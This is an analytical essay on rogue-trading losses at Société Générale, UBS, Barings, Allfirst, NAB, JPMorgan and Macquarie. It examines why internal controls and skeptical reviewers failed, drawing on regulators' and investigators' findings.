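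The new manager had no specific experience of trading. He compared the desk's net position with its limit but did not examine his traders' positions and earnings in detail, and he told the inspectors that he trusted his traders to answer questions, including those from control staff. Kerviel declared earnings of €43 million for 2007, six times the year before and 59% of the desk's total. He attributed €25 million of that to trading competitors' warrants, but the inspectors calculated that he could have earned only about €3 million that way. In the wider division, 14 of the 143 traders earned more than he did from trading for the bank's own account, so his total alone was not a clear warning. The warning was that the profit was too large for his job, which a manager could notice only by knowing what the job should earn.

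In November 2007 Eurex, the exchange where Kerviel traded DAX futures, also sent the bank two letters asking about his trading. One question concerned the purchase of 6,000 contracts, worth nearly €1.2 billion, in two hours. The compliance staff asked Kerviel for an explanation and checked it only by sending it to his manager, who did nothing. The explanation contradicted Eurex about whether Kerviel had been buying or selling, and did not fully answer the questions. In the bank's defense, Eurex was wrong about whether he was buying or selling, and it did not reply when the compliance staff offered a conference call in December.

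### The controls that did not exist

The inspectors blamed missing controls as well as credulous staff. The bank had no controls over canceled or modified trades, trades with delayed start dates, trades with placeholder counterparties, positions with a high face value, or provisions made during the month. The inspectors thought that any one of these controls would probably have revealed the fraud. The Commission bancaire added that the bank had once checked provisions daily, but stopped in 2006 after it automated the monthly check.

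Some of these controls would have needed little skepticism. A limit on the desk's gross position, which adds purchases and sales together instead of offsetting them, would have exposed tens of billions of euros when the net position was almost zero. If the bank had required Click Options to confirm each trade at once, the subsidiary would have had no record of Kerviel's trades. A reviewer would have needed more skepticism to use a report on canceled trades. The inspectors found 358 suspect futures trades with no counterparty and accepted that a few were probably honest mistakes, so someone would have had to ask Kerviel about them and decide whether to believe him.

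The bank also had evidence that Kerviel could not easily falsify. From April 2007, his main account generated on average a quarter of the margin deposits that the equity derivatives division owed on its German futures, and up to 60% in early November. The broker's daily statement listed these requirements by account, but the staff who received it were responsible for covering the total and did not know that one of the accounts was Kerviel's alone. A monthly breakdown of the cost went only to an executive five levels above him.

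Société Générale was seeking damages from Kerviel, so it had an interest in describing its staff as dutiful and him as ingenious. The regulator, the Commission bancaire, judged the bank more harshly on much the same facts. It found serious failings in supervision. It said the control staff gave priority to clearing anomalies, knew too little about fraud, and did not investigate deeply enough even when Kerviel's explanations had gaps. They also had no means of noticing that many anomalies came from the same trader. The Commission reprimanded the bank and fined it €4 million. Revue Banque, a French banking journal, points out that the Commission penalized the bank for failures of internal control and did not decide whether the trades were fraudulent.

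PwC (2008), the accounting firm that the bank's directors hired to diagnose the weaknesses, concluded that several key controls were missing and that staff had confused resolving a discrepancy with checking that its explanation was true. PwC worked mainly from the inspectors' findings and did not investigate the fraud itself, so its agreement with them is not independent confirmation. According to Société Générale's *Report of the Board of Directors to the General Shareholders Meeting* (2008), the bank addressed both problems. It introduced limits on face value and controls over canceled trades, and planned a fraud prevention team and staff training in recognizing fraud. The program would cost more than €100 million over two years.

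### Kerviel's defense and the courts

Kerviel admitted entering false trades but insisted from the start that his superiors knew what he was doing, as Mediapart's *Questions grow over SocGen's 2.2 billion euro tax rebate* reports. His superiors denied this to investigators. The inspectors concluded that neither his managers nor his colleagues knew how he hid his positions or how large they were. However, the inspectors worked for the bank and had not been able to interview his former manager or listen to every recorded call. His managers knew about some unauthorized trading, because he and the former manager had exchanged emails about his one-day bets since November 2004. But tolerating those bets does not show that anyone knew about positions thousands of times larger.

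In October 2010 a Paris court convicted Kerviel of breach of trust, forgery, using forged documents and fraudulently entering data in a computer system. It sentenced him to five years in prison, two of them suspended, and ordered him to pay the bank €4,915,610,154, the whole loss. The appeal court upheld the judgment in 2012. The conviction for breach of trust makes it hard to argue that managers authorized the trades, but they could still have missed what they should have noticed.

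That negligence later reduced the damages awarded to the bank. On March 19, 2014, the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, upheld Kerviel's conviction but overturned the damages award. The legal commentary *Faute contre fraude* (2016) explains that the court abandoned a rule that had stopped criminal courts from reducing damages when the victim of a deliberate offense was also at fault. In September 2016, the appeal court in Versailles found Kerviel "partially responsible" for the loss and cut the damages to €1 million, about 0.02% of the original sum. The judges said the bank's faults had played a "major and decisive role," according to Mediapart's *French court slashes SocGen trader Jérôme Kerviel's damages to bank*.

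The ruling partly favored each side. Société Générale (2016) welcomed the finding that Kerviel was liable and stressed that he had taken the positions without the bank's knowledge. Les Petites Affiches (2016), a French law journal, noted that the Versailles judges began by restating his full criminal responsibility. In a separate dispute over his dismissal, an appeal court held, in a passage quoted by the Cour de cassation (2021), that serious gaps in the bank's internal control had made the fraud possible but had not made his misconduct any less grave.

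## Why did UBS repeat the failure after reviewing itself for it?

In July 2008, six months after Société Générale disclosed its loss, UBS's Operational Risk Control unit carried out what it called the Rogue Trader Review. The unit considered the FSA's *Market Watch* advice and assessed how exposed UBS was to a similar fraud. It concluded that UBS could not entirely prevent unauthorized trading, but it found no weakness that a trader could exploit systematically over a long period. That December, Kweku Adoboli, a UBS trader in London, began hiding unauthorized trades and continued until September 2011.

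The reviewers had nevertheless identified most of the weaknesses that would help him, and had suggested a separate review of the exchange-traded fund (ETF) business where he worked. The unit completed a follow-up in December 2010. The FSA described both reviews in its notice, along with what it learned about the summer of 2011.

| Weakness found in July 2008 | Follow-up in December 2010 | Summer of 2011 |
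|---|---|---|
| Reports on canceled and amended trades did not reveal abnormal patterns | New software, the Supervisory Control Portal, had helped supervisors see them | Reports on Adoboli's desk did not run or went to the wrong people |
| Supervisors lacked information about their desks | The portal had improved supervision | The desk's new supervisor did not receive the reports |
| Support and control staff did not challenge traders enough | Communication and training had dealt with this | Staff accepted Adoboli's explanations |
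| The ETF business was complex and might need its own review | Unnecessary, because internal auditors had recently covered the desk | Adoboli lost $2.3 billion there |

The follow-up conclusions describe what UBS had done about each weakness but give little sign that anyone tested whether those measures had worked. Operational Risk Control could have picked some of the ETF desk's old breaks and asked how staff had closed them. Adoboli had been using false trades for two years by then, so there were false trades to find.

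Other parts of UBS already had contrary evidence. In June 2010, internal auditors reported that desk supervisors did not always receive the reports they needed and that Compliance was not monitoring how supervisors used the portal. The auditors graded these problems as medium risk, which meant that they did not have to report them to the board's committees and could close them on documentary evidence, without a full test. A check on trades with extended settlement dates also stopped running in November 2010, a month before the follow-up, according to trial testimony reported in Fox Business' *UBS checks flawed at time of alleged rogue trades, UK court told*. After the loss, UBS (2011) admitted that at the end of 2010 it was not operating the control in its equities business that required counterparties to confirm trades settling more than 15 days ahead.

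UBS had also been warned about failing to challenge its staff. In November 2009 the FSA fined the same London branch £8 million, partly because its wealth management business had not challenged employees properly. UBS repaired that business but, in the FSA's view, did not properly consider whether other businesses had the same fault. Euromoney's *UBS's operational risk management unit used rogue trader loss events data* reports that UBS's operational risk staff also had access to a database of case studies of loss events. These staff knew what rogue trading looked like, but training them to challenge traders did little to change what they were rewarded for.

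### The hidden positions

Adoboli used futures to bet on American and European share indexes. Four days after discovering the fraud, UBS (2011) explained that he had offset these bets in the bank's records with fictitious ETF trades, which made his positions appear hedged. He gave many of the false trades distant settlement dates to delay when anyone would expect payment. He also recorded real futures trades late and entered others with a counterparty named only as "internal." The front office risk system accepted these without requiring a matching entry from another desk.

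The real position peaked at $12.1 billion on August 8, 2011, more than 100 times the desk's daytime limit, according to the trade publication Financial Planning. Adoboli had bet that share prices would rise, but they fell. He closed the position on August 11, and it accounted for about $2.1 billion of the loss. He lost the rest on later bets that prices would fall. A reviewer therefore had to stop him before August 11 to prevent most of the loss.

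### Operations and its "messy desk"

The Operations Division handled confirmations and reconciliations, so its staff were among the first to see the false records. But UBS had not given the division a specific mandate to control risk. The FSA described the division's role as facilitation, which helps explain its culture of helping traders clear breaks. Much of the information Operations gave managers was designed to improve efficiency and tidy the records, rather than to reveal patterns by desk or trader. By that standard, closing a break on the trader's word was better than leaving it in the backlog while looking for evidence.

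Some middle office staff wanted jobs in the front office, and the FSA thought this might have led them to favor the traders' interests. The evidence is thin, because the independent investigators the FSA relied on made no findings about particular people.

Junior employees had also become so used to the desk's poor records that they did not investigate its many breaks or tell their managers about them. An analyst whose job included resolving those breaks testified that 20 or 30 trades could be missing from the books on a given day. "I thought it was just a very messy desk," he said, according to Fox Business' *Accused UBS "rogue trader" was chased over problem trades*. In a chat on July 12, 2011, he suggested that Adoboli change a settlement date. Prosecutors described such changes as one of the main ways Adoboli hid his positions. The analyst said he knew nothing about false trades and was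 repeating a solution Adoboli had given him several times.

The matching worked at least part of the time. Two internal reconciliations showed that some futures trades had no other side, and one of these trades appeared on the daily list of exceptions from mid-July until Adoboli reversed it in August. A junior employee accepted his explanation. Operations then cleared the exception, so Product Control never heard about it.

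### Suspended losses and a persistent accountant

Product Control, the unit that validated the desk's profit and loss, could temporarily leave a gain or loss out of the result while staff corrected a booking error or waited for a price. Adoboli himself typically requested these suspensions, so the person whose results were being checked could ask the checker to leave out a loss. In August 2011 he requested suspensions worth $1.6 billion, and a junior controller neither challenged them adequately nor referred them to a superior. Until August 18, the daily profit report did not show suspensions separately, which made them hard for more senior staff to notice.

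On August 11, the day Adoboli closed his largest position, he asked to hold back $1 billion of losses, blaming conflicting entries by the desk and Operations. A contractor who helped review the desk's results agreed to the request. The contractor found the explanation believable because markets were volatile and the control accounts were already "in a mess." He later testified that the sum was enormous and that he had not investigated further, according to a Reuters report on the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline.

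William Steward, an accountant in Product Control, asked more questions. He was told of a $3.57 billion discrepancy in August and spent several weeks trying to resolve it. Adoboli told him that he had taken a shortcut under time pressure instead of booking every trade. "It wasn't very impressive, but it made sense," Steward testified (Bloomberg, 2012). He understood most of Adoboli's explanations but not all of them. He also said that the bank often had much larger discrepancies and had resolved all of them, according to The Local's *UBS trader hid deals in complex web, jury hears*. That history gave him a sensible reason to expect an innocent cause, but a discrepancy can disappear without anyone learning what caused it.

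Telling senior people did not help much either. The July balance sheet check revealed a break of 209 million Swiss francs. Senior staff in the division learned of it on August 19, and a risk committee learned of it on August 24. The committee decided that no money was at risk, and Adoboli cleared the break a week later. Unlike many employees at Société Générale, some at UBS did tell their superiors about anomalies, but the superiors were also too willing to believe the trader.

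Steward kept pressing, and on September 14 he called to ask why Adoboli's explanations did not match the accounts. He was told that Adoboli had gone to a doctor's appointment. Adoboli then emailed him to admit that the hedges were fake, as The Local's *UBS accountant recalls rogue trade panic* describes. Steward's persistence ended the fraud, but Adoboli had lost most of the money more than a month earlier.

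### Profits and broken limits

The desk's managers had better opportunities to prevent the loss. Its net revenue was $9 million in all of 2010, $21 million in the first quarter of 2011 and $52 million in the second. Managers expected some growth because UBS had moved the desk into a new division in April and raised its limits, but revenue grew several times faster than the limits did. The risk positions recorded at the end of each day could not account for the profits, yet neither the managers nor Product Control asked for a detailed explanation of the trades that earned them, which they could have done without suspecting fraud.

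Between June 23 and July 15, the desk also broke its risk limits four times. In one breach, it made $6 million from a position of more than $200 million, at least twice the limit. The supervisor first congratulated the desk, then reminded it that it needed permission and informed his own superior. In another, Adoboli asked for permission to hold too large a position overnight. Managers took no specific action on the other two breaches. These positions were small compared with the hidden ones, but the supervisor knew about them and could have asked for a full list of the desk's trades.

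On August 8, the day the hidden position peaked, Operations told the managers about breaks caused by late futures bookings. The supervisor replied that he had spoken to Adoboli, who would deal with the breaks that day. Eleven days later, the managers learned about the one-sided internal futures. Adoboli said he had been too busy to book some ETF trades and had entered the futures in their place. The managers focused on the bad record-keeping he had admitted to. They told him in writing that it was unacceptable, but they did not properly investigate whether his explanation was true.

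FINMA's *UBS trading losses in London* (2012), the Swiss financial regulator's summary of its own investigation, found that Adoboli's reviewers relied too much on trust in their dealings with him. It also criticized UBS for giving him bonuses, pay increases and a place on a junior management program after he had clearly and repeatedly broken compliance rules. Control staff who saw this had little reason to think an objection would be welcome.

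Adoboli's lawyers argued that his bosses ignored doubtful trading as long as it made money. According to MyJoyOnline, a fellow trader testified that he had known since early 2011 about the secret "umbrella" account, in which Adoboli hid profits and losses, and had decided not to report it. But UBS's head of operational risk control told the court that he had seen nothing in the investigations to suggest that anyone else took part. The jury convicted Adoboli of two counts of fraud and acquitted him of four counts of false accounting. Mr. Justice Keith sentenced him to seven years in prison and said that Adoboli had booked the fictitious hedges to mislead the back office (*Sentencing remarks of Mr. Justice Keith*, 2012).

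### The Supervisory Control Portal

The portal was UBS's main improvement after 2008. It collected data from the systems in which traders recorded deals and measured risk, and showed supervisors each desk's profits and risks. It could also produce reports of canceled, amended and late trades for a supervisor to review and approve. Adoboli depended on such trades, so a supervisor who read these reports carefully would have had a good chance of catching him.

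The desk's supervisor never received the warnings. When UBS moved the desk in April 2011, responsibility passed from a manager who sat near the traders in London to one in the United States. The portal kept sending the ETF report to the London manager. FINMA found that he received and acknowledged warnings about the desk even though he was no longer responsible for it. An acknowledgment in the records therefore didn't show that the person in charge had seen the warning.

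The futures report was more important, because Adoboli lost most of the money on futures. It did not work until August 26, 15 days after he had closed his largest position, and then it went only to the traders on the desk. One report that day went to Adoboli himself, and the portal let him sign off trades of his own that UBS later investigated, according to Fox Business.

Operations staff could also flag items by hand for the supervisor, but apparently never did, despite the large number of alerts. In July 2011 the internal auditors reported as a "significant" problem that managers in Equities and Operations had not settled who should check that the portal was receiving complete data. They gave management until December 31 to fix it. Adoboli was arrested three months before that deadline.

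Sending a report to the right manager did not require skepticism. Replacing the human supervisor with an AI model would not have helped if the model had received the same reports. Missing reports were a harder problem, because a supervisor who saw no late futures trades could not tell whether there were none or the software had failed. FINMA found that UBS went several months without producing an important control report and that nobody noticed.

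Senior people at UBS disagreed about how far to blame the software. Finextra reported that the interim chief executive, Sergio Ermotti, told staff that the bank's systems had detected unauthorized or unexplained activity but people had not investigated it enough. The head of operational risk control testified that both people and systems had failed, which fits the evidence better. Reconciliations exposed false trades that staff explained away, and the portal did not show other evidence to the supervisor who should have judged it.

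### What the regulators and UBS changed

The FSA fined UBS £29.7 million, which was 15% of the trading division's annual revenue less a 30% discount for settling early. UBS took back bonuses and withheld half of the deferred pay of employees involved in the failures, more than £34 million in all. FINMA limited the risks the investment bank could take, banned it from making acquisitions and required approval for new business that would make its operations more complex. It also appointed an independent investigator to monitor the repairs and planned to have an audit firm test whether they worked. UBS's 2010 follow-up had no such outside test.

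FINMA had already set out its expectations for all Swiss trading banks in its December newsletter, *Unauthorised trading* (2011). It called for a "critical attitude" among both traders and control staff, and for enough staff with enough training to question trades persistently. It also wanted banks to consider the quality of controls when setting pay, which would address the incentives that training had not addressed.

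Most of its 30 points required less judgment from a reviewer. Banks should limit gross as well as net positions, seek confirmation of every trade, including internal ones, and never let traders approve their own trading. They should keep every control running through a reorganization and check continually that each one works. One suggested test was to enter fictitious trades and see whether the controls caught them. At UBS, this test could have exposed a report that had stopped running and an employee who closed a break without asking for proof.

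By May 2012 UBS said it had corrected the control deficiencies. It introduced mandatory risk training for staff, redesigned supervisors' training and added risk management to employees' performance objectives. Training had also been part of its response after 2008, so the change to performance objectives was probably more important. UBS continued to have problems with software. In September 2025 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission fined it $5 million over a trade surveillance tool that produced many false alerts and did not receive some of the trading data, according to SteelEye's *UBS Fine* (2025), a summary by a company that sells such tools.

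## Is a skeptical reviewer necessary, and is one enough?

A more suspicious clerk might have stopped Kerviel or Adoboli, but a limit on gross positions or a report sent to the right manager might have stopped them too. Investigations of five other losses help distinguish between these explanations.

A review can fail because of the reviewer's disposition, the evidence or the reviewer's authority. When disposition fails, the reviewer has the facts and the power to object but accepts the trader's story anyway. When evidence fails, the facts are missing, false or supplied by the trader. When authority fails, someone objects but cannot stop the trade, hold back the money or make a manager act. To tell these apart, it helps to ask whether a more skeptical person in the same job, better information for the same person, or more authority would have prevented the loss. Often more than one would have.

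### Barings: London doubted the requests and paid them

Barings, Britain's oldest merchant bank, collapsed in February 1995 because of Nick Leeson, the general manager and head trader of its futures subsidiary in Singapore. He was authorized to do arbitrage, buying futures on whichever of the Singapore and Osaka exchanges was cheaper and selling the same amount on the other. This carries little risk because the two positions offset each other. Instead he made huge one-way bets and hid the losses in an error account numbered 88888.

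The Chancellor of the Exchequer summarized for Parliament (Hansard, 1995) the findings of the official inquiry, the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). The hidden loss passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994, and reached £827 million after the collapse. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) adds the cost of closing the positions, which brings the total to £927 million.

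Leeson also ran the back office, so the people who should have checked his trades took orders from him. According to *Not Just One Man*, an unsigned case study that quotes the inquiry at length, he traded on the exchange floor between account 88888 and an account for authorized business, then told the settlement staff to change the recorded prices. On January 26, 1995, account 88888 bought 16,276 contracts at 18,210. The staff recorded an average price of 18,378, which gave the authorized account about ¥1.4 billion of false profit. For 1994, Leeson reported a profit of £28.5 million but actually lost £185 million.

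Separating Leeson's duties could have exposed this without anyone distrusting him. Settlement staff who worked for someone else would have had no reason to change the prices, and a routine comparison with the exchange's records would have revealed any difference. In August 1994 Barings' internal auditors called his two jobs "an excessive concentration of powers." They recommended that he stop supervising the back office, signing checks and signing off reconciliations with the exchange and the banks. Simon Jones, the regional operations manager, told them Leeson would give up these duties immediately. Leeson kept all of them, and no senior manager in London checked.

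At the end of 1994 the hidden loss was still smaller than the group's recorded capital of about £350 million. The Reserve Bank of Australia thought Barings might have survived if it had discovered the loss then. The auditors had identified the right safeguard in time but had no power to put it in place.

London had another chance to catch Leeson each time he asked for money to meet margin calls. In January and February 1995, the London and Tokyo offices sent Singapore $835 million. By the collapse, total funding had reached £742 million, according to The Independent, about twice the group's capital. London could have run Leeson's reported positions through the Singapore exchange's standard margin program and seen that he was asking for far more than they required. Leeson had arranged to keep account 88888 out of the daily reports, but it still appeared in a margin file that London received.

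Several people in London had doubts. From November 1994, the Singapore office usually asked for a round sum, split equally between Barings' own positions and its clients'. The group treasurer, Tony Hawes, told the inquiry that this was "quite too much of a coincidence," but he blamed poor bookkeeping. The manager of the treasury department also thought the split couldn't be right. In February a senior settlements clerk discovered that a clerk in Singapore started with the total and made up the breakdown to match it.

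The payments continued despite these doubts. The Independent reported that Hawes asked for a reconciliation of the client loans, but managers gave the job to Jones and Leeson. When the Singapore exchange wrote in January about a margin shortfall of roughly $116 million in account 88888, Jones let Leeson draft the reply. In a later case against the auditors Deloitte & Touche, a High Court judge found that Barings' management had funded Leeson "without any serious attempt" to investigate why he needed the money, according to BCR Publishing's *High Court finds Deloitte & Touche negligent in its audit of Barings*.

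Barings staff in London were suspicious enough to notice the problem, but they approved the requests for margin without waiting for evidence. If the bank had allowed them to send only the margin they could calculate, they would have had to refuse those requests, whatever they thought of Leeson.

### Allfirst: skipped telephone calls and a $10,000 price feed

John Rusnak traded currencies in Baltimore for Allfirst, an American subsidiary of Allied Irish Banks. He lost $691.2 million, mostly by betting that the yen would rise. The main account is the *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks, p.l.c., Allfirst Financial Inc* (2002), by the law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz and the consultancy Promontory Financial Group. It is often called the Ludwig report, after Promontory's founder. The firms had only 30 days, and Rusnak refused to speak to them, so they called their findings preliminary.

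Rusnak hid his losses with pairs of false options. Suppose he recorded selling a same-day option for $10 million and buying a similar one-month option for the same price. No cash would change hands. By the next morning the first option would have expired, and Allfirst's books would show a $10 million asset that did not exist. Before that asset expired, he would replace it with another false option.

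Anyone who understood options should have been puzzled, because an option that lasts a month should normally cost more than one that expires today, and the holder of a valuable option would not let it expire unused. But a reviewer could have caught Rusnak without understanding options, by asking the supposed counterparties. They were real banks in Tokyo and Singapore that could have said at once that they had made no such trades.

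Allfirst's policy was to confirm every trade. The employee responsible skipped these pairs because they involved no net payment and he would have had to call Asia in the middle of the night. He said this had been approved at a meeting in early 2000, but the investigators could not confirm his account, and the practice had begun before then. They concluded that Rusnak had bullied or cajoled him.

Direct confirmation would therefore have exposed the false options on the first call. Allfirst valued Rusnak's trades using exchange rates downloaded from his Reuters terminal through his own computer, and he altered them to make his results look better and keep his reported losses within his monthly limit. Rates from an independent source should have revealed breaches of that limit, but the false options would still have appeared in the books as assets.

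| Safeguard | Barings | Allfirst |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties | Altered prices and the hidden account | Little by itself, because the back office was already separate |
| Direct confirmation | Positions in account 88888, from the exchange's records | The false options |
| Independent prices | Differences between recorded and actual trade prices | Altered exchange rates and breaches of the loss limit |

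Separating duties was less effective at Allfirst because the traders, risk staff and back office all reported to the same treasurer. The treasurer often deferred to Rusnak's supervisor, who defended Rusnak whenever anyone questioned him.

One reviewer, an analyst in Allfirst's risk assessment group, did object to the price source. In July 2000 she wrote, "This is a failed procedure," and noted that traders could manipulate the rates. A colleague in risk control told her that the bank would not pay $10,000 for a separate feed to the back office. She pursued the problem herself instead of alerting senior management. In early 2001 she and her successor obtained the spreadsheet and found that the yen and euro cells bypassed Reuters. The group lowered one of its risk ratings to "Weak," but the more prominent overall rating fell only to "Acceptable." The back office began using a safer download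 in October 2001, 14 months after her first note.

Even then, nobody checked whether Rusnak had exploited the weakness. Internal auditors were reassured because his prices matched independent ones when the bank fixed the problem, but he seems to have stopped altering them in April, around the time the analyst asked for the spreadsheet. The bank's loss grew from $300.8 million at the end of 2000 to $674 million a year later.

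Rusnak also fed false figures into the bank's value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on all but the worst days. Allfirst simulated 1,000 changes in exchange rates and used the tenth-worst result. The employee responsible for independently checking the figure relied on a spreadsheet that took data from Rusnak's computer, including trades he claimed to have made late in the day. Rusnak used such entries on 52 of 58 days that investigators sampled. Comparing them with the next day's records would have shown that the trades did not exist.

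The auditors could have found a false option by random sampling. In August 2000 they checked whether staff had confirmed 25 transactions, but only one was a currency option, and it was genuine. About half of the 63 currency options on the books were false, so a random sample of *n* options would have had a roughly 1 − 0.5^*n* chance of including at least one false one, which is 50% for one option and about 97% for five. Checking four more options would probably have helped more than telling the auditors to be suspicious.

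### National Australia Bank: warnings that managers ignored

At National Australia Bank (NAB), risk warnings reached managers who could have acted on them. Four currency options traders had hidden losses to protect their bonuses. The bank first estimated the damage at A$180 million, then doubled its estimate to A$360 million (Rajwade, 2004, *Internal control of derivatives*). PwC and the bank supervisor, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), both published investigations in March 2004.

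NAB's traders routinely broke their risk limits, according to *Report damns NAB's internal controls while regulator demands changes*. The Risk.net article *NAB releases Apra report* describes how APRA criticized complacent and unquestioning line managers for failing to heed signals from the market risk system. The front office put profit first and was dismissive of risk management. A regimented culture discouraged staff from taking problems to the board.

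PwC found that managers also did not act because known problems with systems and data gave them little confidence in the desk's VaR figures. They could therefore treat a breach as a faulty number. Such doubts can be reasonable, but the desk kept trading while they were unresolved. If the bank had required the desk to reduce its positions until someone corrected the figure, the traders would have had a reason to help fix the data.

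PwC found that regulators and other market participants had also given warning signals, according to the Irish Examiner. Financial Standard's *APRA raised risk management concerns in January 2003* (2004) reports that APRA had raised the concerns with the bank's board. Junior staff alerted management after the traders had escaped detection for up to three months, according to The Irish Times' *NAB traders exploited loopholes*. The bank dismissed four senior managers along with the four traders.

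In a letter published by the Parliament of Australia, Catherine Walter, a director of the bank, told the board that it could not present PwC's report as independent. PwC replied that APRA's separate inquiry had supported its findings, according to East & Partners' *PwC boss lays down the law to Walters*. Both investigations found that managers failed to act on warnings.

NAB's main failure was its line managers' attitude. The risk staff's problem was instead that they could report a breach but could not make those managers respond.

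### JPMorgan: a broken limit and a new model

JPMorgan's loss in 2012 resulted from a failure of risk control rather than rogue trading. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its surplus deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies will default. Managers knew about the portfolio, and the traders recorded their trades but later valued them too favorably. A task force of JPMorgan's management and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported on the loss in early 2013.

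The limits gave plenty of warning. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches between January and April 2012. By mid-April, the office had exceeded one limit, on its sensitivity to changes in the price of credit risk, by more than 1,000%. In January, it had also broken its VaR limit and pushed the whole bank over a separate bank-wide limit for four days. Senior managers, including the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit, expecting a new VaR model to bring the office's figure down.

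The office began using that model at the end of January, and its VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. The portfolio had not become safer; its net size roughly tripled in the first three months of the year, from $51 billion to $157 billion.

JPMorgan had an independent Model Review Group, the kind of reviewer that American regulators had called for in their 2011 guidance on effective challenge. But the analyst who built the new VaR model had never built one before. The model ran on spreadsheets, and someone had to copy data between them by hand. Through a simple mistake, one spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. For a rise from 1.00% to 1.10%, this would give a change of about 4.8% instead of about 9.5%. The task force concluded that the error probably halved the measured volatility and so lowered the VaR.

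The Chief Investment Office pressed for quick approval of the model because it was over its limit. The task force found some evidence that the pressure made the review group work faster, and thought it might also have made the reviewers more willing to overlook the model's operational flaws. The reviewers were experts outside the trading office and had a formal right to refuse, but they were still under pressure to meet a deadline set by the office that needed their approval.

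A reviewer who doubted everything could also have made the wrong decision at JPMorgan. Another of the bank's models estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, close to the actual loss, and the office's senior market risk manager dismissed the result as "garbage." He was skeptical of the warning but not skeptical enough of the portfolio, and he needed a reason to hold unwelcome and welcome numbers to the same standard.

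The bank had the authority to stop the trading, and on March 23 the head of the office, Ina Drew, ordered the traders to stop. By then their positions were too large to sell without heavy losses. If each breach had required the office to reduce its risk unless someone outside it approved an exception, the bank would have had to make that choice in January, when the portfolio was much smaller. The new model would still have weakened the VaR limit, but not the limits that used other measures.

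### Macquarie: trades that software explained automatically

A more recent rogue trader worked at the London branch of Macquarie, an Australian bank. Between June 2020 and February 2022 he recorded 426 fictitious trades to hide losses on a commodities desk. Closing his positions cost about $57.8 million. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which replaced the FSA in 2013, described the failures in a November 2024 notice and fined the branch £13 million. The FCA's *MBL fined £13m for serious control failures that allowed trader to conceal* (2024) identifies him as Travis Klein.

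Macquarie's main failure was that its staff checked incomplete evidence. Each day, operations staff compared the futures trades in Macquarie's own system with the exchanges' records, but the comparison left out trades with a future clearing date, the date on which they were due to reach the clearing system. Klein kept postponing the clearing dates of his false trades, so they did not show up as mismatches. Including every trade in the comparison would have prevented him from hiding them this way.

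Repeatedly changing the dates should also have exposed him. Between June 2020 and December 2021, he was responsible for 70% of the desk's canceled, amended or backdated trades (9,269 of 13,311). Supervisors received a weekly report of such trades, but the data ran to thousands of lines, so they relied on a summary. Until May 2021 the summary left out futures cleared through exchanges. After that, "auto-explain rules" marked them as explained, on the assumption that the daily comparison covered them. A count for each trader would have shown supervisors that most of the trades were his.

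The staff also failed to challenge Klein. Product controllers had to investigate backdated trades only if their effect on profit exceeded $50,000. They told him the threshold, and he used offsetting false trades to stay below it. He warned them about changes in advance, gave brief or untrue explanations, and approached junior controllers individually. In July 2020 operations staff noticed that some of his trades had no match at the exchange and told a supervisor, but nobody followed it through. In November 2021 at least one operations employee knew about the future clearing dates, and the fraud continued for three more months.

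He also gave the valuation staff 46 falsified broker quotes, 63% of all the quotes he provided. As at Allfirst, the bank could have prevented this by getting prices directly from their source, which Macquarie has since required.

The FCA criticized the bank for relying on human judgment to decide which breaks to investigate and report, which supports the view that hard rules can work better than a reviewer's attitude. But the auto-explain rules were also hard rules, and they passed Klein's trades every week. Automating a check helps only if someone has tested the assumption behind it. Macquarie's review committee approved a provisional set of these rules while questions about the daily comparison remained unanswered.

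Macquarie knew about weaknesses before the fraud began. Two outside reviews had criticized its controls against unauthorized trading by January 2020, and its internal auditors found related problems the next month. The bank set up a repair project but gave it few dedicated staff and no clear overall plan. The FCA thought the repairs would probably have exposed the fraud much earlier.

In February 2022, he closed a trade and reopened it the same day, causing a limit breach that appeared in a routine risk report. Staff reported their concerns that day, and he confessed at a meeting the next day. Macquarie (2024) stresses that the firm itself detected the trading. It did so after 20 months, through a mechanical alarm that employees took seriously.

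### Disposition, evidence and authority

Each loss involved more than one of the three failures, but they were not equally important in every case.

| Case | Disposition | Evidence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barings | London staff blamed strange requests on poor bookkeeping | Leeson controlled the records | Auditors could not make managers separate his duties |
| Allfirst | An employee accepted excuses for not confirming trades | Prices and VaR data came through Rusnak's computer | The analyst's warning took 14 months to produce a repair |
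| NAB | Line managers did not question repeated breaches | Managers distrusted the VaR figures | Risk staff could not make managers act |
| JPMorgan | Managers explained away limit breaches | A flawed model reduced the reported risk | Breaches did not force the office to cut its positions |
| Macquarie | Controllers accepted weak explanations | The daily comparison left out the false trades | Auditors' findings went into a weak repair project |

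Better evidence would have made the biggest difference at Barings, Allfirst and Macquarie. Staff there could have found the fraud by calculating a margin requirement, telephoning a bank or including every clearing date. Several controls that Société Générale lacked could also have exposed the fraud there. Managers at NAB and JPMorgan already had warnings, so a rule that made the traders reduce their risk would have been more useful than another report.

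A bank therefore needs someone who will refuse to let a busy or profitable desk waive the mechanical checks, but it does not need a skeptic at every check. In all five cases, traders or managers weakened, postponed or avoided a safeguard, often for reasons that sounded practical, such as a small team, an expensive data feed or an unreliable number. The cases cannot show how often skepticism or a hard rule succeeds, because a fraud that a bank stops on the first day rarely leads to a public inquiry.

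Allfirst's discovery of its fraud is the best example of the three working together. In December 2001 a back-office supervisor noticed two option tickets without confirmations on an employee's desk. The employee said they did not need any. The supervisor replied that all trades needed confirmation, and that these two did not offset each other anyway because they expired on different dates. He said he then told the employee to confirm them, but he did not check whether the employee had. On January 30 he found two more unconfirmed tickets and ordered the employee to call the Asian banks that night. The banks contacted either had no record of the options or did not trade that kind of option.

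Rusnak promised to get confirmations from his broker, and by Friday morning he had left 12 on the employee's desk. He had forged them on his computer and kept them in a file named "fake docs." A reviewer who checked only that the confirmations existed could have closed the matter. The back-office staff thought the documents looked false and insisted on confirming the trades by telephone. Rusnak threatened to resign, and his supervisor warned that losing his profits would force job cuts in the back office. The staff stayed until one or two o'clock on Monday morning trying to reach the Asian banks, and Rusnak did not come to work that day.

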